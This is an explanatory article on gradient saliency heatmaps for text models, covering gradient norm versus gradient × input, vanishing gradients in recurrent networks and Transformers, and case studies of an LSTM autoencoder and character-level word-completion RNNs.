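# Gradient heatmaps of how sequence models use earlier tokens when reconstructing text

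## How a gradient heatmap over text is computed

A gradient heatmap over text is a coloured grid that shows how a neural network's output depends on its input. Each row is one piece of output, and each column is one piece of input. The colour of a cell shows a derivative, which is roughly how much the score of that output would change if the network's numerical representation of that input changed slightly. The technique comes from image recognition, where taking the same derivative at every pixel shows which parts of a picture a classifier's decision depends on. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) was among the first papers to apply it to words. Developers now use these heatmaps to look for the cause of a wrong word, or for signs that a model relies on input it should ignore.

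### Tokens, logits and the main kinds of network

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "_sp" and "ending". Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a vector stored as a row in a table of numbers. From this point on, the network computes only with vectors.

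Given the tokens so far (the prefix), a language model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write a text, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) express the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

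A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores information about the earlier text in a hidden state. At step t it computes a new state from the old state and the current embedding, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, eₜ), using the same function F at every step. Everything it retains of the earlier text has to fit into that one vector. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much stored content is kept and how much new content is added at each step.

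An encoder-decoder has two networks: an encoder that reads a source text, and a decoder that generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result and the tokens generated so far. In the recurrent version that Li and colleagues used, the encoder passes on a single vector for the whole sentence. Encoder-decoders are usually used for translation. An autoencoder is an encoder-decoder whose desired output is the source text itself.

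A Transformer keeps one vector for every position, instead of a running state, and updates all the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, for each position, attention takes a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, with weights it calculates from the vectors themselves, and adds the result to that position's vector. A second block then transforms each position's vector separately. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This design has no separate encoder, so any source text forms the beginning of the prefix.

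### From a target score to a row of the map

Suppose a language model has read "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". Computing the heatmap row for "Paris" takes five steps.

1. Choose the output position and a target score, which must be a single number. Here it could be the logit of "Paris".
2. Run the model forward on the prefix and keep the intermediate values.
3. Backpropagate, which means applying the chain rule from the target score back through every layer until it reaches the embeddings. Each prefix token now has a derivative vector with as many entries as its embedding.
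4. Reduce each of those vectors to one number, the token's attribution.
5. Colour one cell per prefix token, then move on to the next output token.

Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights. Computing a heatmap uses the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and needs only the derivatives with respect to the input.

The map needs rows because step 1 allows only a single number. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that an explanation of this type covers one candidate token at one time step, so the analyst has to repeat it at each step of a longer output. The analyst can choose which number to use. Ferrando and colleagues mention logits and probabilities as the common options. Captum, the open-source library that Miglani and colleagues describe, uses the log-probability of the target text, summed over its tokens if there are several, and also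 accepts other quantities, such as the entropy of the output distribution.

The token doesn't have to be one that the model would have picked. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) let translation systems translate freely and also forced them to produce a human translation word by word, taking derivatives for each word. Forcing makes it possible to draw a map for any existing text.

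Attention weights can also be shown as a heatmap, with no extra computation, but unlike gradients they don't depend on the target. Ding and colleagues observe that a translation model computes its attention weights before it chooses an output word. Two candidate words for the same position therefore share the same weights, even when they translate different source words, whereas their gradients differ. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, add that an attention weight reflects only one point in the computation, where the vectors may already have mixed in information from other tokens. A gradient covers the whole computation from the embedding to the output.

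Captum puts the prompt along the top of the grid and the target text down the left side. If the columns also include the tokens the model has written so far, that part of the grid forms a triangle, because a token can influence only the rows below its own. An encoder-decoder map has a full rectangle of source columns, since every output token can depend on every source token, and it may also have a triangle of columns for earlier output tokens beside it.

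Each row takes little compute because one backward pass yields the derivatives for all input tokens. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a workstation graphics card, against 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The obvious alternative, erasing the tokens one by one and measuring the change in score, requires many more passes. Bastings and Filippova count n + 1 forward passes for a prefix of n tokens, so a single row over 500 tokens would need 501.

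### Why the derivative stops at the embedding

Tokens are discrete, so "cat" cannot change by a thousandth. Miglani and colleagues note that the lookup from token to embedding is typically not differentiable for this reason, and Captum takes its gradients at the output of the lookup, the first place in the network where a small change is meaningful. But a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no token in the vocabulary, so the derivative describes the model's response to inputs it never receives.

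Ding and colleagues replace the embedding lookup with a matrix product, which can be differentiated. They write the token as a one-hot vector z, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, so the token's embedding e is the product of z and the embedding table W. They then treat the entries of z as continuous. By the chain rule, the derivative of the target score with respect to entry k is g · Wₖ, where g is the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding and Wₖ is the embedding of vocabulary item k. They keep only the derivative for the entry that equals 1, because the zeros stand for words that are not in the sentence. This leaves g · e, the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding.

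When a word occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences use the same row of the embedding table, so differentiating with respect to that row combines their gradients. Ding and colleagues therefore make a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence.

### Gradient norm and gradient × input

Step 4 above leaves open how to turn a vector of several hundred or several thousand derivatives into one number. Two answers dominate.

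The first is the gradient norm ‖g‖, the length of the derivative vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) instead adds up the absolute values of the entries, and Li and colleagues average them. All of these measure how sensitive the target score is to the token's embedding. Shifting the embedding by a small vector δ changes the score by approximately g · δ. Among all shifts of length ε, the one along g produces the largest change, ε‖g‖, a result that Liu and colleagues prove in general form. The norm therefore measures the most that a small disturbance of a given size at this token could change the score. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that raises the score from one that lowers it.

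Gradient × input is the dot product g · e from the previous derivation. It estimates a token's contribution to the target score relative to a baseline, here the zero vector. Replacing the token's embedding e with zeros shifts it by −e, which changes the score by about −g · e, so g · e is a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop. The value is positive if the token raises the score and negative if the token lowers it.

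A toy model with two tokens shows how much the two can differ. Each embedding is a single number, and the target score is 2x₁ + x₂. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the score is 5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient norm | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 3 |

The first token ranks higher by gradient norm, because increasing its embedding by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while the same increase at the second token raises it by only 0.1. Gradient × input ranks the second token higher, because setting its embedding to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2, while setting the first to zero lowers it only to 3. If the score were 2x₁ − x₂, the gradient norms would be the same, but the gradient × input contributions would be 2 and −3.

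Bastings and Filippova use "sensitivity" for the effect of a change in the input and "saliency" for the marginal effect of the actual input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction, using the terms "local" and "global" attribution. Many other papers call either quantity saliency, so the formula shows which one a paper means more reliably than the name does.

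In the toy model the contributions add up to the score exactly, 2 + 3 = 5, because the model is linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a linear model every attribution method that meets three common axioms must coincide with gradient × input. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the model's output relative to the baseline. On a smooth non-linear model, the contributions can differ from the score by a large remainder. For example, if the score for a single token is tanh(x), a curve that flattens out towards 1, then at x = 3 the score is 0.995 and the derivative is about 0.01. Gradient × input is only about 0.03, although setting x to zero would remove the entire score. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, calls this gradient saturation and warns that it affects both measures. Integrated gradients and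 SmoothGrad try to correct for it by averaging derivatives, the first along a path from the baseline to the input and the second over noisy copies of the input.

Experiments give mixed support to gradient × input, although it seems the better founded of the two methods for finding which tokens a prediction depends on. Ding and colleagues compared their dot product with the averaged absolute gradient of Li and colleagues by checking which source word each method linked to each translated word. For German to English, the dot product had a lower alignment error rate with a convolutional network (33.1 against 39.0), but a higher one with an LSTM (47.5 against 41.0) and with a Transformer (77.7 against 51.1). Averaging over noisy inputs brought both methods to 36.4 on the Transformer, which suggests that noise in the raw gradients was the main reason for the poor results. Agreement with reference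 alignments is a test of plausibility, however, since a translation model may depend on words that no human annotator would link.

Liu and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on the tokens with high attribution, using six recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with up to 4 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens of a passage by attribution, replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent with zero vectors, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of English passages, the summary score was −1.30 for the gradient norm of the logit, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for tokens chosen at random, where a more negative value means a larger drop. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, each gradient measure had the better average six times, sometimes by no more than the error margin. Both measures find important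 tokens far better than random selection does, but multiplying by the embedding brings no consistent gain, even though gradient × input approximates the effect of zeroing out tokens. Bastings and Filippova point out that in all tests of this type the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from its strangeness alone.

### How the derivative reaches an early token

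The structure of the network between the embedding and the target score matters for a heatmap, because it determines how the derivative propagates back to tokens far before the output.

In a recurrent network there is only one way back, through every hidden state in between. For a target score s at step n and the embedding of token k, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂eₖ = ∂s/∂hₙ · ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ · … · ∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ · ∂hₖ/∂eₖ

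Each factor in the middle is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every entry of one hidden state with respect to every entry of the previous state. The gradient for a token ten steps back contains ten of them. In a network whose hidden state is a single number, with hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + eₜ, every Jacobian equals w and the product is w¹⁰. Over those ten steps, the gradient shrinks to about 0.35 of its size when w = 0.9 and 0.001 when w = 0.5, and grows to about 2.6 times its size when w = 1.1.

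Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when the derivative shrinks in the same way with full matrices. The size of each Jacobian cannot exceed the norm of the recurrent weight matrix (the most by which it can stretch a vector) times the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and ¼ for the sigmoid. If this product stays below 1, the derivative shrinks exponentially with distance. This is the vanishing gradient problem. In the exploding gradient problem, the derivative grows exponentially instead. Both names come from training, where the same chain of Jacobians carries the error signal back in time. According to *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), most later work on recurrent architectures has been motivated by the vanishing gradient problem. The best-known result is the LSTM. Along its memory path,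 the factor at each step is mainly the value of a gate, and a gate that stays at 0.99 still passes on 90 per cent of the signal after ten steps.

A recurrent heatmap that fades towards older tokens can therefore be an accurate record of the derivative without showing that the network has stopped using those tokens. Li and colleagues saw this in a simple recurrent network trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the map gave almost all its weight to the second clause and none to the first. Yet the network correctly rated the sentence as very negative. It rated "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the negative rating must have come from the first clause.

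The analysis by Pascanu and colleagues offers one way to understand such cases. When the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the hidden state is settling towards a stable value that it would also reach from any nearby starting point, so a small change to an early token has no lasting effect. A larger change, such as a different word, could still send the network to another stable value and reverse the output, but the gradient measures only the effect of small changes.

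In a Transformer, attention can carry information from the first position to the thousandth in a single layer. The derivative of the final vector with respect to an early embedding is a sum over all forward paths from that position to the last, and each path has one Jacobian factor per layer, as *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) explains. In a 16-layer model, each path therefore has 16 factors, whether the token is two positions back or 1,000. In a recurrent network, the path from a token 1,000 positions back would have 1,000 factors.

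Earlier tokens have more paths to the final position than later ones, even though all the paths have the same length. With two layers and ten tokens, the first token can reach the tenth position by ten routes, one through each position it might occupy after the first layer. The tenth token has only one route, which stays at the tenth position through both layers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses the attention-weighted sum of these paths to bound the sensitivity. It also finds that, under certain assumptions, the output of an infinitely deep model would depend only on the first token. One strong assumption is that the attention weights don't depend on the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) objects that in a real Transformer, changing an embedding alters the weights as well as the vectors they multiply.

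The tilt towards the beginning appears in practice. When Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model a random walk of numbers to continue, recent values mostly scored higher in their map, as expected for a series without recurring patterns, but the very earliest tokens also had raised scores. The researchers attribute this to the attention sink, in which trained Transformers direct a large share of attention to the first token regardless of its content. A bright first column in a Transformer heatmap may therefore have little to do with the text there.

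## An LSTM that rebuilds its input sentence

One of the first gradient heatmaps for text reconstruction comes from an LSTM autoencoder that Li and colleagues trained in 2015. An encoder LSTM compresses an English sentence into a vector, and a decoder LSTM reconstructs the sentence from that vector. They chose this task because it is easy to visualise, since anyone can see which source word each output word should correspond to. The heatmap has columns for the source and for the prefix the decoder has already written, so readers can compare how strongly each affects the next word.

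### The model and its saliency score

Li and colleagues trained the model on 4 million English sentences, averaging 22.5 words, from the machine translation corpus WMT'14. They followed the training protocol of *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), which used one LSTM to encode an English sentence and another to decode it into French. Each LSTM in the translation system had four layers of 1,000 cells, and each word embedding had 1,000 entries. The encoder's final state, 8,000 numbers in total, became the decoder's starting state.

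The autoencoder has no attention, so the source sentence can affect the output only through the decoder's starting state. The decoder may predict the right word because its hidden state still contains information about the source word, or because the prefix alone makes the word likely, as it would for any language model. After "the plot is", for example, "boring" is a fairly good guess even without the source.

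To measure how much each earlier word matters, Li and colleagues begin with a first-order Taylor expansion. It approximates the target score S, as a function of a word's embedding e, by a linear function:

S(e) ≈ w(e)ᵀe + b, where w(e) = ∂S/∂e

Here w(e) is the vector of derivatives at the actual embedding, w(e)ᵀe is its dot product with the embedding, and b is a constant. They define saliency as |w(e)|, the absolute value of each derivative. Every word in the autoencoder has 1,000 of these values, and the heatmap shows their average. The cell for earlier word k is therefore

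(1/1000) · Σ_d |∂S/∂e_{k,d}|

where d runs over the 1,000 dimensions of the embedding. The term w(e)ᵀe in the expansion is gradient × input. By keeping only |w(e)|, Li and colleagues measure sensitivity instead, which has no sign.

### Two observations from one heatmap

Li and colleagues draw two conclusions from the heatmap. The first is that the decoder has learned to link each output word to the matching part of the source. When the decoder is about to rebuild "hate", the source region around "hate" has more influence, and the same happens with "movie", "plot" and "boring". The training data contain no labels for these links.

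The second conclusion is that the source loses influence as the prefix grows. When the decoder reaches "boring", the prefix words "plot" and "is" have higher saliency than "boring" in the source. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gradual shift from copying to language modelling, in which the words already written increasingly determine the next one. The two conclusions are compatible because the first compares source words with one another and the second compares the source with the prefix.

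Both rest on a single displayed example. The paper doesn't report an average over sentences, the source's share at each output position, or how often the autoencoder rebuilds a sentence correctly. Such limited evaluation was common at the time. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe the evaluation of visualisations as "often limited to qualitative examples". A simple way to measure the source's share would have been to divide the sum of the source cells by the sum of the whole row, then average the result over a few thousand unseen sentences for each output position. Later researchers measured similar shares in translation models.

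Differences in brightness between rows also depend on the target score, which Li and colleagues do not specify for the autoencoder. For their sentiment classifiers, they differentiated the training loss. If they did the same here, all the derivatives in a row would shrink as the model became more certain of the correct word, so a confident prediction would produce a dim row regardless of what it depended on. The comparison of "plot" and "is" with the source word "boring" avoids this problem because all three cells are in the same row.

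### How distance could produce the fading

Gradients in a recurrent network tend to shrink with every step they travel back, so the fading may come from the number of steps rather than a change in what the decoder relies on.

Suppose the sentence has n words and the decoder predicts the first word directly from the encoder's last state. If the encoder reads the sentence forwards, it reads word i at step i and then takes n − i more steps. The decoder takes i − 1 steps, one for each earlier word, before it predicts word i. The model therefore predicts every word n − 1 steps after reading it.

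If the encoder reads the source in reverse, i − 1 encoder steps remain after it reads word i. The decoder again adds i − 1 steps, so the total distance between a word and its reconstruction is 2(i − 1). This ranges from 0 for the first word to 2(n − 1) for the last.

The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) gives the distances as n and 2i − 1. Both are larger by one because the tutorial's decoder reads a start symbol first. The tutorial treats a perfect match between source and output positions as an extreme case for translation, but in an autoencoder the positions match this way for every sentence.

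The following table gives the distances for a nine-word sentence ending in "the plot is boring".

| Output word | Matching source word, read forwards | Matching source word, read in reverse | Average source word, either order | Previous prefix word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 0 | 4 | none |
| 5th | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 9th ("boring") | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

With reverse reading, distance alone could make the matching source word fade. If each step preserved 90 per cent of the gradient, the derivative for the matching word would fall from 100 per cent at the first word to 43 per cent at the fifth and 19 per cent at the ninth. With forward reading, it would be 43 per cent for every word.

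Forward reading would not remove the problem, though. Li and colleagues' second conclusion concerns the influence of the whole source, and the average distance to the source grows by one step with every output word in both reading orders. The distances in the row for "boring" are also uneven in both orders. The prefix words "is" and "plot" are zero and one steps away, while "boring" in the source is eight or sixteen steps away, depending on the order. Even a decoder that relied equally on all three words could produce a map in which the two prefix words were brighter.

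The first conclusion is safer. Distance alone cannot explain a bright region that moves from "hate" to "movie" to "plot" as the output advances. If distance were the only influence, the same source column would be brightest in every row, either the last source word with forward reading or the first with reverse reading.

The autoencoder probably read its input in reverse, although the paper does not confirm this. Li and colleagues list the equations of their recurrent networks in an appendix but do not mention reading order there. However, they followed the protocol of Sutskever and colleagues, who considered reversal one of their main technical contributions. Reversal raised Sutskever and colleagues' translation score from 25.9 to 30.6 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with reference translations. They believed it helped because it placed the first few source words very close to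 the first few output words, making the connection between them easier to learn, even though the average distance stayed the same. *A Hierarchical Neural Autoencoder for Paragraphs and Documents* (Li, Luong and Jurafsky, June 2015), a companion paper on LSTM autoencoders for longer texts, has the same first author and embedding size, and lists reversing the input documents among its training details.

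The 90 per cent used above is only an illustration, and the real effect of distance may be much smaller. If the LSTM's gates stayed at 0.99, the derivative would keep 85 per cent of its size after sixteen steps. Sutskever and colleagues found that networks trained on reversed sources did much better on long sentences, although they had at first expected reversal to make the later words of a translation less certain by moving their source words further away. This result concerns translation quality rather than gradients, but it shows that a decoder can still use the source over a long path. One could separate the effect of distance from the decoder's reliance on the source by training two autoencoders that differ only in reading order and comparing how the source's share changes over the sentence. Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

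Logic also gives us reason to doubt that the decoder comes to rely on the prefix instead of the source. Suppose the autoencoder correctly rebuilds two sentences that are identical except that one ends in "the plot is boring" and the other in "the plot is interesting". When the decoder reaches the last word, the prefix is the same in both cases and only the encoder's vector differs. The source must therefore determine which adjective appears, however faint its cells are. The cells for "plot" and "is" could be bright because these words restrict the choice to adjectives that suit a plot.

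### Low gradients on words that decide the output

Li and colleagues found a case of this kind in the sentiment classifiers they study in the same paper. They trained three classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with a sentiment label for every phrase. The classifiers were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The heatmaps for these classifiers show each of the 60 embedding dimensions separately instead of one average per word.

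The simple recurrent network rated "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, although its heatmap did not emphasise the first clause. The LSTM's heatmap emphasises that clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's emphasises both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear network.

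Distance alone does not explain why the first clause is dark. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" is about as far from the end, yet it stands out in the maps of all three networks, including the simple one. The words in between must therefore matter. In a simple recurrent network with tanh units, a strong later clause can push the hidden state into the flat part of the tanh curve. This reduces the gradient for all the earlier words, even if they determined which side of the curve the state is on.

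Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the problem also occurs in LSTMs, even though the LSTM's map looked right here. They used artificial time series with 100 steps and 100 features per step, filled with random noise. They added 1 to the noise in a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Only this block distinguishes the classes, so a network that classifies the series correctly must be using it.

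When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of the series correctly, but the overlap between its absolute gradients and the input values was 0.000. With the block in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100 per cent and the overlap was 0.019. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM did little better than chance (53.4 per cent), so its blank map there is uninformative. Overlap values are generally low, partly because the measure also counts the noise cells. The highest value for the middle block was 0.124, for an LSTM that Ismail and colleagues modified so that every step could directly use all earlier inputs. This gives the gradient a short path to early steps, much as attention does in a Transformer.

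These series are not text and are much longer than the sentences Li and colleagues used, but the measure is the same absolute derivative. The result matters for the autoencoder because it shows that an LSTM can depend almost completely on an input while the gradient with respect to that input is close to zero.

In text, a word's position and meaning also affect the gradient. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, examined this with the bidirectional sentiment LSTM that Li and colleagues had released. Its two halves read the same sentence in opposite directions, so if only distance mattered, the heatmap would be brightest at the end of the sentence for one half and at the beginning for the other. Across 1,104 sentences of at least 19 words, Arras and colleagues saw this nearly symmetrical pattern only when the target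 was the "neutral" class. For the other four classes, most of the attribution fell in the second half of the sentence, possibly because reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. The relative weight of distance and content in this network's maps therefore depends on the target score.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, also ran a perturbation test on the same released network, using test sentences of ten words or more. They removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, in order of attribution, and recorded the loss of accuracy. They scaled the results so that random removal scored 0 and occlusion scored 100. Occlusion sets each word's embedding to zero in turn and ranks the words by the change in the class probability.

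| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 35 |
| Gradient × input | 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score backwards through the network, keeping the total roughly constant from layer to layer. The squared gradient norm ranks words in the same order as the gradient norm, which is closely related to the averaged absolute derivative in the autoencoder heatmap. The squared norm identified words that mattered, but far less reliably than the other two methods. Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between gradient norm and gradient × input in recent Transformers, so the weakness may be specific to recurrent networks or to sentiment classification.

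*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which shares two authors with the earlier heatmap paper, measures the effect on a model of erasing input words, embedding dimensions and hidden units. It also uses reinforcement learning to find the smallest set of words whose removal reverses a decision. Erasure captures the effects of large changes that a derivative misses, but it can mislead. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another, a task in which the correct attributions are known. Gradient × input placed 98 per cent of the attribution on the two relevant positions, while occlusion, a form of erasure, placed only 25 per cent there. They suspect that the networks became unreliable when a number was missing because they had always seen two during training. For the autoencoder, replacing "boring"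 in the source with another adjective would therefore be a better test than deleting it. If the decoder, given the same prefix, then wrote the new adjective, the source would still determine the last word.

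## Three recurrent networks completing words

Li and colleagues made their heatmap for a single network, an autoencoder. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) uses the same kind of heatmap to compare three: an LSTM, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) and a Nested LSTM. Each network reads a text one character at a time and predicts the whole current word. In the interactive article, readers can select any character to see which earlier characters affected the prediction there and which words the network predicted.

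Madsen drew the maps because accuracy alone may not show how a network makes its predictions. Most words are easy to guess once most of their letters are known, so a network that doesn't use the preceding words can still score well.

### How the three units store information

All three networks update a hidden state at every character, but they use different rules. An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state c, which holds its longer-term content:

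cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and g is the new content computed from the current character and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state h.

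A GRU has no separate cell state. Its update is

hₜ = uₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − uₜ) ⊙ gₜ

where the update gate u does the work of both the forget gate and the input gate. If an entry of the state takes in 30 per cent new content, it keeps 70 per cent of the old. An LSTM can keep all of the old content and still add something new.

Moniz and Krueger (2018) introduced the Nested LSTM in *Nested LSTMs*. It replaces the addition in the LSTM's cell update with an inner LSTM, which has its own gates and cell state. The inner LSTM receives fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ as its previous hidden state and iₜ ⊙ gₜ as its input, and its output becomes the new outer cell state. The inner cell can therefore hold information for a long time without exposing it to the current prediction. Moniz and Krueger plotted the values of individual cells over a text and found that the inner cells changed more slowly than those in either layer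 of an ordinary two-layer LSTM.

Madsen considered such plots weak evidence about memory in general, because one cell's behaviour depends on the feature it tracks. The alternative was to measure how much each earlier character affects the output.

### The task and the connectivity measure

The training data came from text8, 100 megabytes of cleaned-up Wikipedia text. Madsen cut it into sequences of up to 200 characters, with no partial words, and used 456,896 of them for training. The network is trained to predict the whole word at each of its letters and at the space before it. At that space, it has seen none of the word's letters and can use only the earlier text. The number of weights in the output layer implies a vocabulary of 16,384 words, plus symbols for padding and unknown words.

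Madsen calls the measure connectivity. For output position n and an earlier character t, it is

connectivity(t, n) = ‖∂z(n)/∂xₜ‖

where z(n) is the logit of the correct word at position n and xₜ is the network's input at character t. This is a gradient norm. The target is always the correct word, even when the network gives that word a low probability.

### "Learning", "grammar" and "schools"

Madsen discusses three words from one passage. One is "learning", of which the networks had seen only the first two letters. The LSTM and the GRU both suggested the right word, and the GRU gave it a higher probability. The GRU's map also showed a stronger connection to the earlier word "advanced". The Nested LSTM's map showed almost no connection to earlier words, and its suggestions were only common words beginning with "l". The maps and the suggestions agree here, but the suggestions are firmer evidence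 because the scale of raw gradients can differ between networks.

"Grammar" occurs twice in the passage. At the first occurrence, there was little context, and none of the networks suggested the word until they had read at least four of its letters. At the second, the GRU needed one letter, while the LSTM and the Nested LSTM again needed at least four. The letters are the same both times, so the GRU's improvement must come from the additional context. The earlier "grammar" is the most likely reason, but replacing it with another word would test this. In the GRU's heatmap, earlier words have the most influence at first, and the letters of "grammar" itself become the main influence as more of them become available.

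In the third case, the LSTM was sensitive to context but did not use it successfully. After the first letter of "schools", its heatmap spread over almost the entire sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with the highlighted words. Madsen concluded that this LSTM was capable of long-term memorisation but not long-term contextual understanding.

The definition of connectivity explains how this can happen. A gradient norm has no sign, so a bright character may have lowered the logit of "schools". Even a higher logit does not guarantee a better prediction, because the softmax probability also depends on the logits of all the other words. Suppose "schools" has a logit of 2 and its only rival has a logit of 4, which gives "schools" a probability of 12 per cent. If the context raises both logits by 1, the map for "schools" would be bright, but the probability would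 still be 12 per cent.

The LSTM's map shows that the network's state can retain information about distant characters. A map that covers most of a sentence suggests that at least some gates stayed close to 1.

### What the accuracy figures add

| | GRU | LSTM | Nested LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 52.01% | 51.40% | 47.10% |
| Test cross-entropy (lower is better) | 2.1170 | 2.1713 | 2.4950 |
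| Layers of 600 units | 2 | 2 | 1, with two internal memories |
| Weights in the recurrent part | 4.3 million | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |

The GRU and the LSTM are only 0.6 percentage points apart, which seems surprising given how much their maps differ. Madsen therefore split the test results by the number of letters the network had already seen. The GRU did better with few or no letters, and the LSTM did better with more. These advantages largely cancel in the overall average.

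This breakdown is stronger evidence for the GRU's use of context than the maps are. It covers the whole test set instead of one passage, and it measures correct predictions without using gradients. But it gives little information about how far back the GRU uses context, because a word the network predicts from the previous word counts the same as one it predicts from a word 100 characters back.

The Nested LSTM's result is harder to interpret. Madsen's main text gives all three networks two layers, but the appendix lists the Nested LSTM with one layer and two internal memories, as in the table. It has exactly as many recurrent weights as the LSTM, so a lack of weights does not explain its lower accuracy. It may have been less accurate, and made little use of context, because it was still at an early stage of training. Madsen went through the training data twice, whereas Moniz and Krueger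 went through text8 40 times and obtained the opposite ranking. In predicting the next character, their Nested LSTM needed 1.445 bits per character on the test set, against 1.466 for a two-layer LSTM with the same number of weights.

Madsen argues for the method more than for the GRU and is cautious about generalising. The maps allow a comparison only on the same dataset and on a specific example, and the ranking probably depends heavily on the hyperparameters (settings such as layer size and learning rate) and the application.

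### Averaging the influence over a whole corpus

One way past the single example is to average derivatives over many sentences. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, did this with language models that read whole words. They differentiated the network's state instead of its output, so their method needs no target word. It works as follows:

1. For each position in a text, compute the derivative of every entry of the state with respect to every entry of the embedding τ words earlier. With 256 state entries and 64 embedding entries, this gives a matrix of 16,384 derivatives.
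2. Average these matrices over all positions, separately for each delay τ.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the average matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair links a direction in the embedding space to a direction in the state space, and its singular value is the factor by which a small shift along the first is carried over to the second.

The largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly the state responds to the best-preserved feature of a word τ steps back. Its share of the sum of all singular values measures how selective the memory is. A high share means only one or a few features of the old word still affect the state.

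In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 900,000 training words, σ₁ fell sharply over roughly the first five words. Some influence remained after more than 20 words, concentrated in fewer directions. The derivatives are signed, so opposite influences in different sentences cancel in the average, and the curve can understate how much a word affects the state in any one sentence.

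*State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, a later and longer paper by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Without this step, a network with widely spread embeddings can have small gradients just because a meaningful difference between words corresponds to a large distance between their embeddings. Before rescaling, σ₁ at delay zero was 2.66 for a model that learned its own embeddings and 0.55 for a model with pre-trained ones. After rescaling, the model with pre-trained embeddings had the larger values, and they declined more slowly.

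The longer paper also compares types of network. In a simple recurrent network, σ₁ was practically zero for words more than 20 steps back. The GRU's σ₁ declined slightly more slowly than that of the LSTM's cell state, and its memory became selective more gradually. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the GRU's single update gate makes it less flexible about what it keeps. As with Madsen's LSTM and "schools", a longer-lasting influence did not bring better predictions. The GRU's test perplexity was slightly worse than the LSTM's, at 108.2 against 103.8 (lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word).

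The LSTM's curve varied little across three training runs with different random starting weights, but it differed greatly between types of word. Verwimp and colleagues fitted an exponential decline to σ₁ for individual words and found that the influence of "the" fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1.5 words, while that of "congressional" did so about every nine words.

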